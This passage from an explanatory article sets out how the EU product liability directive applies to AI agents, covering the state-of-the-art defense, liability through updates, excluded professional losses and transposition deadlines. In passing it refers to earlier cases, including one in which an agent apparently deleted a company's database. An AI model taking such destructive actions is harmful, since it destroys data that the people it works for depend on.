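The directive also has a state-of-the-art defense. The developer escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Showing that other labs hadn't discovered it isn't enough. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 1997, under the previous directive, that the defense depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on usual industry practice. If academics had published a benchmark that exposed the flaw, the developer would probably lose the defense even if it had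 never run the benchmark. Member states can remove the defense in some circumstances.

American courts mostly look at the time of sale, but the directive extends the period for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, including through updates. A developer that learns of a flaw after release and could fix it with an update therefore can't defend itself by saying it didn't know about the flaw at the time of sale.

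The EU directive covers a narrower range of losses. Only natural persons can claim, and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. It covers the woman with the brain damage, but not the greenhouse owner's $20,000 of dead plants or PocketOS's deleted database. The greenhouse owner and PocketOS would have to rely on contracts or national negligence law. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

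Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write the directive into national law. In December 2025, Germany's cabinet approved a bill to do so. If a country misses the deadline, plaintiffs there can't enforce the new presumptions directly against a developer, because a directive doesn't by itself bind private companies. Courts in that country must still interpret existing law to match the directive as far as they can.

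Agents put on the market before the deadline initially stay under the old rules. But if a developer substantially modifies an agent after the deadline, for instance with an update that changes its risks, the law can treat it as a new product. Agents that developers update every few weeks may therefore soon fall under the new rules.
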